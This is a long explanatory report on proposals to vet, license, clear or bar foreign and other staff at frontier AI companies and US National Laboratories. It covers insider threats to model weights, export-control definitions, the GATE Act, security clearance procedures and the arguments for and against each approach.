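# Nationality limits, security clearances and vetting for staff at frontier AI companies

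## Who works at frontier AI companies, what an insider could take, and what has been proposed

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its DeepMind laboratory), Meta and xAI, and they recruit researchers worldwide. Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and is cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. It includes people who have since become US citizens and Americans who took a degree overseas, so it does not show how many employees a given restriction would affect. The companies publish no figures of their own.

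Some US officials, lawmakers and campaigners see this workforce as an espionage risk, because someone inside one of these companies could pass its technology to a foreign government. They have proposed remedies ranging from barring staff by nationality to vetting each employee according to what he or she can access.

The question became urgent in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department told the company on 12 June that foreigners, including its own foreign staff, could not use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a government licence. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the head of the chipmaker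 Nvidia admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset.

### What an insider could take

An insider is someone who misuses authorised access, whether alone or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited or blackmailed them. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer who now advises companies, described both threats to Reuters, in a report The Straits Times ran as *Help wanted*: employees who steal trade secrets, and outsiders who use blackmail or coercion to exploit a company's weak points, including its executives. A hacker who breaks in from outside is not an insider, even if the loss is the same. In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's systems and took details about GPT-4, though OpenAI says the intruder reached only chat channels open to the whole company. A rule about who may work at OpenAI would not have applied to that person.

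The most valuable thing an insider could take is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. The weights and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers connect) together make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Anyone with both and enough computing power can run the model, and the company that built it cannot monitor how they use that copy, switch it off or keep its safeguards in place.

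Weights are also awkward to steal. A frontier model has many billions of them, so nobody can memorize them. A thief has to reach the files, copy them and move the copy out of the building or across the network, and the company has a chance to block or record each step. OpenAI, for example, keeps weights out of its engineers' main shared code repository. It also cuts its computers off from the wider internet unless someone approves a connection, according to a 2025 Financial Times account cited in Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*.

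Algorithmic secrets are a company's unpublished methods, including how it prepares training data, which changes to a model's design worked, and which expensive experiments failed. An engineer who understands a method can take it without copying anything, and no network filter will catch what she remembers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls on civilian technology, uses this reasoning to justify its interest in foreign staff. Its *Deemed Export FAQs*, guidance from before 2013, says that "there is no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

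For methods, then, a company's main defence is to limit who learns them. OpenAI calls its version "information tenting": only certain employees know about a new algorithm or product, and they may discuss it only in certain places. This does not stop people who already know a method from sharing it, and know-how can leave without espionage when employees change jobs. Wilkins also reports that Meta offered OpenAI developers signing bonuses as high as nine figures, and any who accepted presumably took what they knew with them.

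In practice, the distinction between files and memory is less clear than this, because people write methods down. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). Most of the code was in one repository, and much of the research documentation was on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace chat program Slack. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

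OpenAI says that it has restricted access to sensitive work, and that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor the critical details of its models. Its account and the employees' may both be true, since the company's reply is firmest on weights and the employees were complaining about everything else. One insider has been convicted of stealing written methods. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found a former Google engineer guilty of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material for China's benefit.

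A company's plans and relationships can also be valuable to a spy. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports remarks by Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI. She argues that a spy who never stole a model would still do damage by learning what a company is working on and who its partners and adversaries are. A hidden microphone in a meeting room would pick up this kind of information but would be useless for stealing weights.

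Finally, an insider could use models that the company has not released. Just Security describes these internal versions as typically more capable and less constrained than the public ones. Some of their answers may themselves be sensitive. Before a release, for instance, companies test whether a model can help someone build chemical or biological weapons or break into computer systems, and such a test could show the tester information that the government controls. A user could also, in principle, ask the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the replies, a technique called distillation.

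File-access records do not capture any of this, because the model produces the information on request. Just Security therefore recommends that companies log what their staff ask internal models and what the models answer. A few employees could do harm without taking anything, because they can disable a model's safeguards.

### Visas, green cards and citizenship

A foreign-born employee of an American company may have one of several legal statuses. A work visa lets someone stay for a limited time, usually to do a particular job. A green card makes someone a lawful permanent resident, who may live and work in the country indefinitely but remains a citizen of another country. The government protects refugees and people with asylum because they fear persecution at home. A naturalised citizen was born a foreigner and later became American.

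A *foreign national*, in ordinary use, is anyone who is not a US citizen. *Foreign person* is an export-law term that covers fewer people. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, reproduced in CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code, excludes citizens, lawful permanent residents, and a protected group that includes refugees and people with asylum. The separate rules on arms exports exclude the same groups, under the definition in eCFR's *Foreign person*. People on work and study visas do count as foreign persons, according to UW Research's *Foreign Person*, a University of Washington guide.

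A researcher on a work visa is both a foreign national and a foreign person, a green-card holder is only a foreign national, and a naturalised citizen is neither. The OpenAI engineer in the recording-device case, who has pleaded not guilty, is a Saudi citizen with a green card, so rules for foreign nationals would cover him but rules for foreign persons would not.

Officials, companies and journalists often use "foreign national" and "foreign person" loosely. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, warns that many people treat them as synonyms. In June Anthropic announced that the government had cut off "any foreign national", but the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any "foreign person", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Read strictly, the letter did not cover Anthropic's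 green-card holders. When the department eased the order two weeks later, it referred to Anthropic's "foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Headcounts have the same problem. Critics of foreign access to the US National Laboratories, which are government research centres, point out that about 3,200 Chinese nationals received clearance to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. New Kerala (2026), which relays the figure from the Epoch Times, notes that it leaves out Chinese permanent residents.

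When a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. This is called a *deemed export*. The civilian and arms-export rules differ on which countries count. The civilian rules published by BIS use the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an Indian engineer who becomes British is treated as British even if she keeps her Indian citizenship. The arms-export rules count every country where she has ever been a citizen and any where she holds permanent residency, so a release to her would be an export to both India and Britain.

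### The four kinds of proposal

The proposed remedies fall into four kinds, which differ in who makes the decision, which staff they cover, and what happens to someone who does not pass.

| Proposal | Who decides | Whom it covers | What happens to someone who fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar by nationality | Congress or the administration, once, for a whole group | Foreign nationals, or citizens of named countries | Loses access to the models, or the job, whatever their record |
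| Clear everyone | A federal agency, after investigating each person | All staff on protected work, US citizens included | Cannot do the protected work; the employer must move them or let them go |
| License individuals | The Commerce Department, when the company applies | Foreign persons who would receive controlled technology | Can keep the job but cannot see that technology |
| Vet by access and conduct | The company, possibly with government help | Staff, in proportion to what they can reach | Loses the sensitive access and keeps other work |

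A nationality bar excludes people as a group, without examining them individually. Trump administration officials floated one for frontier companies that would have kept foreign employees away from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept it out of an executive order in June 2026, according to a report in The Information that Just Security summarises. The closest proposal in Congress is a House bill of 13 August 2026 that would stop the National Laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors, and the bill's stated purpose does not mention private companies.

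Requiring security clearances for all staff at frontier AI companies would follow the defence industry's approach. A clearance is the government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. Under the federal rules for defence contractors, in eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*, a cleared employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information, and the company itself must separately be found eligible. Automated checks of official records continue for as long as the person remains eligible. These rules protect classified information, but a frontier company's weights and methods are mostly ordinary commercial secrets, so the government would have to classify them or write a new rule before it could apply the same system.

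Licensing individuals relies on the deemed-export rule, under which BIS requires a licence to give a foreign person controlled technology if sending it to that person's home country would need one. Just Security explains that each application covers one employee and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up with someone else. Until they decide, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work. BIS states that the export rules do not regulate hiring, so a company may employ anyone with the right to work in the country but may need a licence to share controlled technology with them.

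The fourth approach leaves most of the work to the company. Under the version in Just Security, most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test them for weapons or hacking ability, would face a review of their travel, foreign contacts and financial ties. The few who could move raw weights or switch off safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. A company would set this out in a *technology control plan*, its written rules on who may access export-controlled information and under what safeguards.

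The article is mainly about foreign staff, although its method could be applied to any employee. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, security agencies may offer willing AI companies help with personnel vetting, among other things. Google and OpenAI had already tightened their own screening of staff and applicants by June 2024, according to a Financial Times report relayed in PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since advertised for counter-intelligence specialists.

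The approaches can overlap. For example, BIS expects personnel screening in any technology control plan that supports a licence application, so a company that wants licences for its staff will also vet them.

### Prediction, lawfulness and cost

The people who favour these approaches disagree about whether nationality, or a review of someone's contacts, finances and conduct, would identify the few employees who go on to misuse their access. It is also disputed which restrictions a company could lawfully impose on its own, which would need a government order, and whether the export rules apply at all when an employee only uses a model. US law treats *national-origin discrimination* (treating someone worse because of the country or ethnic group they come from) and *citizenship-status discrimination* (treating someone worse because of their citizenship or immigration status) as separate wrongs.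 There is further disagreement about how many researchers each approach would remove or deter, where they would go, and how much an American company would lose without them.

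## The case for barring staff by nationality

A nationality bar is the bluntest of the four approaches, and its supporters see that as an advantage. They are mostly Republican senators and conservative policy groups, and their main worry is China. They argue that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the state's intelligence services, and that officials can pressure those who are unwilling by threatening their parents, siblings or savings in China. They also say that American investigators cannot look up the Chinese records that would show a person's ties to the Communist Party, and that there are too many people to investigate anyway. Since investigators cannot tell who is dangerous, supporters conclude that the only safe course is to bar all Chinese citizens.

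Eleven Republican senators made much of this case in a letter to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, on 13 January 2026. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, organised it. The senators wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to build an AI and supercomputing platform for scientific research. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, they complained that more Chinese nationals come to the department's 17 National Laboratories than it can vet. They added that vetting would miss links to the Communist Party, and that even a researcher with no such links "can be compelled in one way or another by the regime", as The Washington Times (2026) quotes the letter. They asked Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all the laboratories' sites, information and technology.

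Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, applies similar reasoning to private companies. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) argues that staff cannot build models without access to weights and methods, so a company's secrets are only as safe as its least trustworthy researcher. He says about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degree in China, and infers that they are probably Chinese nationals. Some will have become Americans since, so the real share of Chinese nationals is lower. He also argues that Chinese industrial espionage has often worked through Chinese nationals living abroad rather than through professional intelligence officers.

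Mahmood concludes that "unvetted foreign nationals" at AI companies pose a tremendous insider threat. His warning covers only those who have not been vetted, and he does not propose barring staff by nationality. His recommendations include minimum security standards for AI developers and legal protection for employees who report security failings, and none of them limits who may work at a company. A reader could accept nearly every step of his argument without supporting exclusion.

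### What Chinese law compels

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask for that help. Cotton and Senator Mike Lee of Utah described the duty more broadly in a second letter to Wright on 23 June 2026, which Lee's office published as *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). They wrote that the law obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate on demand, "regardless of where they reside".

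Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law does not mention residence, and specialists in Chinese law disagree about how broadly to read it. Some read it as a general statement of civic duty and think the phrase "in accordance with the law" limits what intelligence agencies may ask for. Others think the phrase limits very little, because the Communist Party controls the courts that would have to enforce it, and they point out that other articles of the law let intelligence officers work abroad. The law also punishes people who obstruct intelligence work, but it is unclear whether this would apply to an engineer in California who quietly ignored a request.

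The dispute matters less in practice than the senators suggest in their letter. Police in Shanghai cannot detain someone in San Francisco. Any leverage they have over her comes through her family, her property or her wish to go home one day, and they would have it even without Article 7.

The statute does matter to the argument in one respect, because it gives a reason to draw the line at citizenship. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and becomes American loses Chinese citizenship and is no longer under the statute's legal duty. Without the statute, the case for a bar rests mainly on staff having relatives in China, which naturalisation does not change.

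### Family pressure, missing records and too many people

Supporters of a bar have themselves presented evidence that China also pressures people who are not its citizens. On 29 April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage (*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Citing a report from April 2025, they wrote that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy. They added that the intimidation reaches ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, as well as Chinese citizens, and that people with relatives or money on the mainland are especially exposed.

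If that is right, a Chinese-born researcher with an American passport and a mother in Wuhan is about as vulnerable as a colleague on a work visa, but a nationality bar would miss her. It would also exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family had emigrated, although Beijing has much less to threaten him with. Taking the evidence at face value would mean sorting Americans by ancestry, which US discrimination law generally forbids employers to do. The FBI also rejects the idea behind such sorting, and MeriTalk quotes its position that "the adversary is not the Chinese people or people of Chinese descent or heritage".

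Supporters can reply that a rule does not have to catch everyone to be worth having. An employer can check citizenship from a document in a minute, but establishing someone's family ties takes an investigation. Naturalised citizens have also been through the government's immigration checks. These are reasonable arguments for a bar as a quick first filter, which is a more modest claim than the senators' claim that only exclusion is reliable.

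There is little public evidence that Beijing has coerced an employee of a frontier AI company. Both Mahmood and the Grassley–Banks letter rely on the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. In the senators' account, Ding acted because Chinese policy encouraged the growth of a domestic AI industry, and a later indictment described programmes that offer researchers salaries, research funds and laboratory space. Those are inducements, which could tempt a person of any nationality. Mahmood quotes a former researcher's worry that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to anyone who knows the secrets. Supporters can answer that coerced people rarely come forward because doing so would endanger their relatives. That is fair, but it means that nobody knows how common coercion is.

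The point about records is stronger, because an American investigator can call a university in Ohio to ask about a former student but cannot expect a straight answer from a security bureau in Hubei. Party membership, which the senators singled out in January, would be weak evidence even if investigators could confirm it. The party has 98 million members, many of whom have probably never met an intelligence officer.

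Congress could ease the shortage of screeners by paying for more of them. The shortage also matters more at the laboratories, which have thousands of short visits, than it would at an AI company, where the number of people with access to the weights may be fairly small.

A simple calculation illustrates Mahmood's remark about the least trustworthy researcher. Suppose that 500 people have access to a company's weights and that each has an illustrative one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying the company. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 39 per cent, and it falls to about 22 per cent with 250 people. The company could halve the number either by excluding people by nationality or by removing access from those who need it least. Choosing by nationality lowers the risk further only if the excluded group is riskier than the rest, and supporters have not produced a figure for that.

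### The National Laboratories

The most developed proposal is the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act), which Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate on 11 March 2025. It would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the National Laboratories, both as *visitors*, who have access for up to 30 days, and as *assignees*, who have it for longer. The ban would start on the day the bill became law, and people who already had approval would lose it.

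The bill exempts green-card holders and US citizens. Cotton's office stressed in its press release, *Cotton, Colleagues* (2025), that the sponsors were "not talking about individuals with green cards or dual citizenship". But the bill's text exempts dual citizens only if one of their citizenships is American, so an Iranian scientist who also holds a Canadian passport would apparently be barred.

The energy secretary could exempt individuals. To do so, he would have to consult the department's intelligence director and a senior FBI official, then certify in writing that the benefits to the United States outweigh the risks. He would have to notify six congressional committees within 30 days and give his reasons.

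Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced the House version in August 2026. He told the Washington Free Beacon that the bill keeps access open when "our own counterintelligence professionals determine it serves the national interest". His office reposted the article, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

This waiver is hard to reconcile with the argument for the bill, because if officials cannot judge an individual Chinese scientist, they cannot certify one either. The waiver makes more sense if the problem is the number of people to screen. With exclusion as the default, screeners could concentrate on the few people a laboratory badly wants, instead of spreading their time over several thousand.

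Supporters cite many headcounts that do not all measure the same thing. The Free Beacon quotes a Senate Intelligence Committee finding that the laboratories granted access to about 40,000 foreign citizens in the 2023 fiscal year, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. Cotton's office described them as scientists who "visited", but the committee also counted access to information and technology, which does not require entering a building.

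Cotton and Lee cited the department's own data on Chinese nationals for the 2025 fiscal year: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments, 2,100 people in formal employment, and more than 5,000 uses of the laboratories' research facilities, in person or remotely. These figures can't be added to get a number of people, because one person can account for many uses. The visits and assignments total 3,200, the same as the number of Chinese nationals the laboratories approved the year before, which is consistent with the senators' complaint that the department had not substantially reduced the exposure.

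None of these numbers is a count of thefts. Cotton and Lee were still asking Wright whether any Chinese nationals could reach export-controlled technology, how many could, and what assessments the department's counter-intelligence staff had made. According to MeriTalk, a private intelligence report identified 162 Chinese nationals who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and returned to Chinese universities and research institutes between 1987 and 2021. That figure is closer to a measure of lost knowledge, though going home to a university job is not in itself espionage.

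Some government sites already have narrower bars. The defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, though the energy secretary can grant waivers. The GATE Act would apply a similar bar to the other 14 laboratories, which mostly do work unrelated to weapons.

Since 2011 Congress has also forbidden NASA to spend money on bilateral projects with China or on hosting official Chinese visitors, unless the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity puts no technology at risk. That rule covers dealings with Chinese institutions, so Chinese citizens at American universities could still contribute to NASA research. In September 2025 NASA barred Chinese citizens on US visas from its buildings and networks.

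The GATE Act is unlikely to pass, at least in its present form. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved an earlier version 17–0, but according to Cotton's office, Democrats then kept it out of the annual defence bill. In June 2026 Lee's office said that Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking the current version. The House version had no co-sponsors when it was introduced, though the Free Beacon expected it to win broad bipartisan support. The House and Senate versions will both lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will control the next one.

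A separate House bill would authorise intelligence spending for the 2027 fiscal year. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reports that the bill would deny intelligence funds to any National Laboratory that does not restrict access for nationals of designated countries of concern.

### Proposals for AI companies

All these rules apply to government laboratories, where the government decides who comes in. Private AI companies hire their own staff, and nobody has yet introduced a bill to bar foreign nationals from working at them.

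The Grassley–Banks letters came closest to the subject in Congress. Axios, which broke the story in *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, said the letters focused on insider access as well as hacking. The senators asked Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI how many Chinese nationals each employs, how many of them have privileged access to weights or closely related assets, and how both numbers have changed. They also asked which roles, if any, each company considers too sensitive for Chinese nationals.

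The answers would settle questions such as whether it is feasible to vet everyone with access to weights. The senators set a deadline of 26 May, but the companies' figures were still not public that summer.

Answering the senators' question about closed roles honestly might have been legally risky, because a company that closed certain jobs to some nationalities on its own initiative could face a discrimination claim. The senators did not ask the companies to bar anyone, and they invited them to say what help they needed from the government, so the letters look more like an attempt to gather facts than a step towards exclusion.

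Trump administration officials went further in private. Their plan, which was left out of the June executive order because the industry objected, did not distinguish between Chinese employees and other foreigners. The Commerce Department's 12 June order to Anthropic then revived fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign researchers, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security.

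*Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 October that Humans First, the campaign group that Amy Kremer chairs, had published an "America First AI Policy" platform. On 30 October, Fox News published *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026).

In a Fox interview reported by Mint, Kremer complained that the technology industry has far fewer federal safeguards than other industries. She called for scrutiny of Nvidia's chief executive, who is an American citizen, but her published remarks do not call for companies to dismiss or exclude foreign staff. Visa restrictions would mainly affect people who have yet to arrive or who need to renew their status. They would not have removed the OpenAI engineer arrested in October, who already had a green card.

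The annual defence bill, which Congress passes around December each year, was the obvious place for a new rule in 2026. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three AI measures to the bill, all concerning the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, or remote access to chips. Lau and colleagues describe the negotiations similarly. Neither account mentions a limit on the nationality of AI companies' staff. The final text was still unpublished on 4 December, so it could still include a provision on the National Laboratories.

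### Chinese citizens, adversary countries or every foreigner

The proposals share an argument but differ in whom they would shut out.

| Proposal | Who would lose access | Green-card holders | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven senators' letter, January 2026 | Chinese nationals at the National Laboratories | Not exempted in the request | None requested |
| GATE Act, Senate text of March 2025 | Nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba at the National Laboratories | Exempt | Individual waivers |
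| Plan that officials floated before June 2026 | Foreign employees of frontier AI companies, from any country | Unclear | Unclear |

Cotton is behind both laboratory proposals, but they treat green-card holders differently. In January he and his colleagues complained that the official count left out permanent residents, so "hundreds, perhaps thousands" more Chinese citizens were probably working in the laboratories. His bill would let those permanent residents keep working there.

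The exemption for permanent residents is hard to justify on either version of the argument. A green-card holder from China is still a Chinese citizen, so Article 7 applies to her as much as to a visitor, and settling in America does not make her relatives any safer. The most likely defence is that permanent residents have built their lives in the United States and have more to lose there. But that is a judgement about loyalty and circumstances, the kind the senators say officials cannot reliably make about individuals.

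The bill also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, so the case for it cannot rest on the Chinese statute alone. When the bill came out, Senator Susan Collins of Maine, a co-sponsor, argued only that scientists from hostile countries might steal or sabotage under pressure from their home governments. That reasoning applies to any state that threatens the families of its citizens abroad, but the list omits some of these states, including Saudi Arabia, the home country of the arrested OpenAI engineer.

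Barring all foreign employees would need a different justification, because few people think Canada or Britain would threaten an engineer's parents to obtain model weights. Defenders could argue that allied governments also spy, or that a hostile intelligence service could recruit a Canadian as easily as a Chinese citizen. The recruitment argument applies equally to Americans, whom no version of the bar would exclude.

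## The case for security clearances on the defence-contractor model

Security clearances, unlike a nationality bar, would apply to Americans too. Supporters argue that frontier models are becoming as dangerous as weapons, so the people who build them should meet the same standard as people who build bombers and warheads. Government investigators would look into each person's debts, foreign ties and conduct, and nobody could access the weights or the most valuable methods without official approval.

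Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in his long essay *Situational Awareness*. In the security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), might arrive by about 2027, and that its secrets would then deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. He argued that a country that stole the weights of a model able to do AI research could automate its own research and wipe out the American lead. He thought methods needed protection even sooner, because researchers were already inventing the ones AGI would depend on. He estimated that those secrets could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power.

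Trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and Aschenbrenner thought AI companies could resist ordinary commercial espionage in the same way. But he doubted that any company could hold out against a state that made stealing AI its top priority. Only the government can subject staff to intense vetting, threaten them with prison for leaking, and draw on what the intelligence agencies know about state attackers. He wanted researchers to work in the sealed rooms used for classified material, with clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". The limit on leaving goes beyond the defence industry's rules, which let an engineer with a clearance resign at any time.

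He also wanted far fewer people to know each secret. He wrote that thousands of people across the companies had access to the most important methods, but that probably only dozens at any one company needed the details of a particular breakthrough.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, proposed a narrower version. He compares frontier companies to private nuclear facilities. The government would leave low-risk models almost unregulated, require safety tests and disclosure for intermediate ones, and require federal clearances only for staff working on high-risk models. Officials would identify high-risk models by asking, for example, whether a model can plan and act on its own or has military uses.

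Much of Arnold's evidence comes from the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose researchers interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). By his account, they described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, and a way to work out a small model's design from the electricity its hardware uses. Clearances would not stop these attacks, so this evidence supports better security in general more than it supports clearances.

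Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, argues that no AI programme is secure without "cleared, vetted professionals" to develop, test and monitor it. Her site would profit from greater demand for such people.

Events in 2026 made the comparison with weapons easier to defend. The Commerce Department's June order treated two commercial models as too sensitive to share with foreigners without a licence. In November the head of the intelligence firm Strider said that big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But Washington has not reacted as Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the government has since loosened some export controls and favoured commercial deals. Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies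 would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders still cannot tell whether he was right.

### How a company and its staff get cleared

A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor a company for one and show that the company needs classified information for a particular contract, according to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. The company then has 20 days to send its governance documents, an ownership chart, a security agreement, a declaration of foreign interests and a list of key managers to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most federal vetting.

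DCSA examines the company's parents and investors for foreign ownership, control or influence. It must also clear the most senior manager and the security officers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all taken money from Gulf state funds, so the ownership review could be awkward for them. DCSA does not yet meet its target of completing 90 per cent of these company reviews within 14 days of receiving the paperwork.

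Once the company has its facility clearance, it can put staff forward for clearance. Each person fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, travel, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and family, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph and a psychological examination, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*.

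An official called an adjudicator then weighs the file against thirteen guidelines, which the government published in 2017 as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. They cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities, such as working for a foreign organisation;
- finances, criminal conduct and personal conduct, which includes lying on the questionnaire;
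- alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and sexual behaviour;
- handling of protected information and use of information technology.

Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and facts that ease it. The adjudicator is supposed to judge the whole person, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, which means against the applicant.

Foreign influence is the criterion that matters most for the worry about China. For the Chinese-born American researcher with a mother in Wuhan, an adjudicator would ask how close the two are, what the Chinese government could do to the mother, and whether the daughter's ties to the United States are deep enough that she would put its interests first. Under foreign preference, the adjudicator would look for conduct that favours another country. A second passport does not disqualify anyone by itself. Under finances, unpaid debts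 raise concern because a spy service can exploit them, and unexplained wealth raises concern because it may have come from a spy service.

Chinese records would still be missing from the file, and the rule about doubt turns that gap into a reason to refuse.

Checks continue after someone gets a clearance. Officials used to reinvestigate people every five years or so, but computers now search official records continuously and alert security staff to new problems. DCSA stopped offering most of the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. The new system covers about 984,000 contractor staff, according to ClearanceJobs. Contractors complain that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project, and that nobody can tell them how long the alert will take to resolve.

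The Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, runs its own clearance system. Its Q clearance roughly corresponds to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret, and its adjudicators use the same thirteen guidelines. Under its Human Reliability Program, people who work directly with nuclear weapons or weapons material also face yearly reviews and random drug and alcohol tests. ExecutiveGov reports that the department continuously checks nearly 121,000 cleared staff. This system may be the closest model for frontier AI companies, because it adds stricter checks for the few people who handle the most dangerous material.

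### Only citizens qualify

A 1995 executive order restricts security clearances to US citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners with special expertise. Contractors can request a *limited access authorisation* when a specific government contract urgently needs a foreigner's rare skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorisation never goes above Secret and covers only information that the US government could release to the holder's home country. Investigators must also be able to check the holder's background for the previous ten years. A British engineer might qualify, but a Chinese engineer almost certainly would not.

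A clearance rule would therefore act as a citizenship test without naming any country. It would exclude more people than the GATE Act, which exempts green-card holders. The OpenAI engineer arrested in October has a green card, so he would have been ineligible regardless of his Saudi contacts. So would every Canadian and Indian green-card holder at the company. The researcher with a mother in Wuhan is American, so she could apply.

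Supporters can defend this result on the grounds that officials find it easier to judge the loyalty of someone who has become a citizen, and that a foreigner who leaks can go home to a government that may refuse to send him back for trial. The argument is weaker for permanent residents who have lived in America for decades. Becoming a citizen would solve the problem, but it usually requires five years with a green card, which Indian and Chinese workers often wait many years to get.

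### Clearing 500 people

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 500 people in sensitive roles, that 150 of them are not US citizens, and that the government requires a Top Secret clearance for all 500. The company would have to move the 150 to other work or let them go, apart from any who got an exception. If the government classified the weights as Top Secret, even an exception would not help, because limited authorisations stop at Secret.

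The other 350 can apply. DCSA's 2026 averages for contractors, which ClearanceJobs reported, break down as follows:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

If all 350 applied on 1 January 2027, the average decision would come around 1 September, and some applicants would wait much longer. Together they would wait about 233 person-years.

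Most of them would not be idle for that long, because agencies can make a *preliminary determination*, which lets someone start work after quick checks while the full investigation continues. For high-risk posts, the category that includes Top Secret clearances, these decisions took about 24 days on average in spring 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. The council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers do not have to wait for the final decision.

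If 80 per cent of 350 people could start after 24 days and the other 70 waited the full 243, the total wait would fall to about 65 person-years. This is probably optimistic. The 80 per cent figure appears in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), which also shows that only about half of agencies supplied data. The figure includes jobs that involve no secrets, and permission to start a job is not always permission to see classified information.

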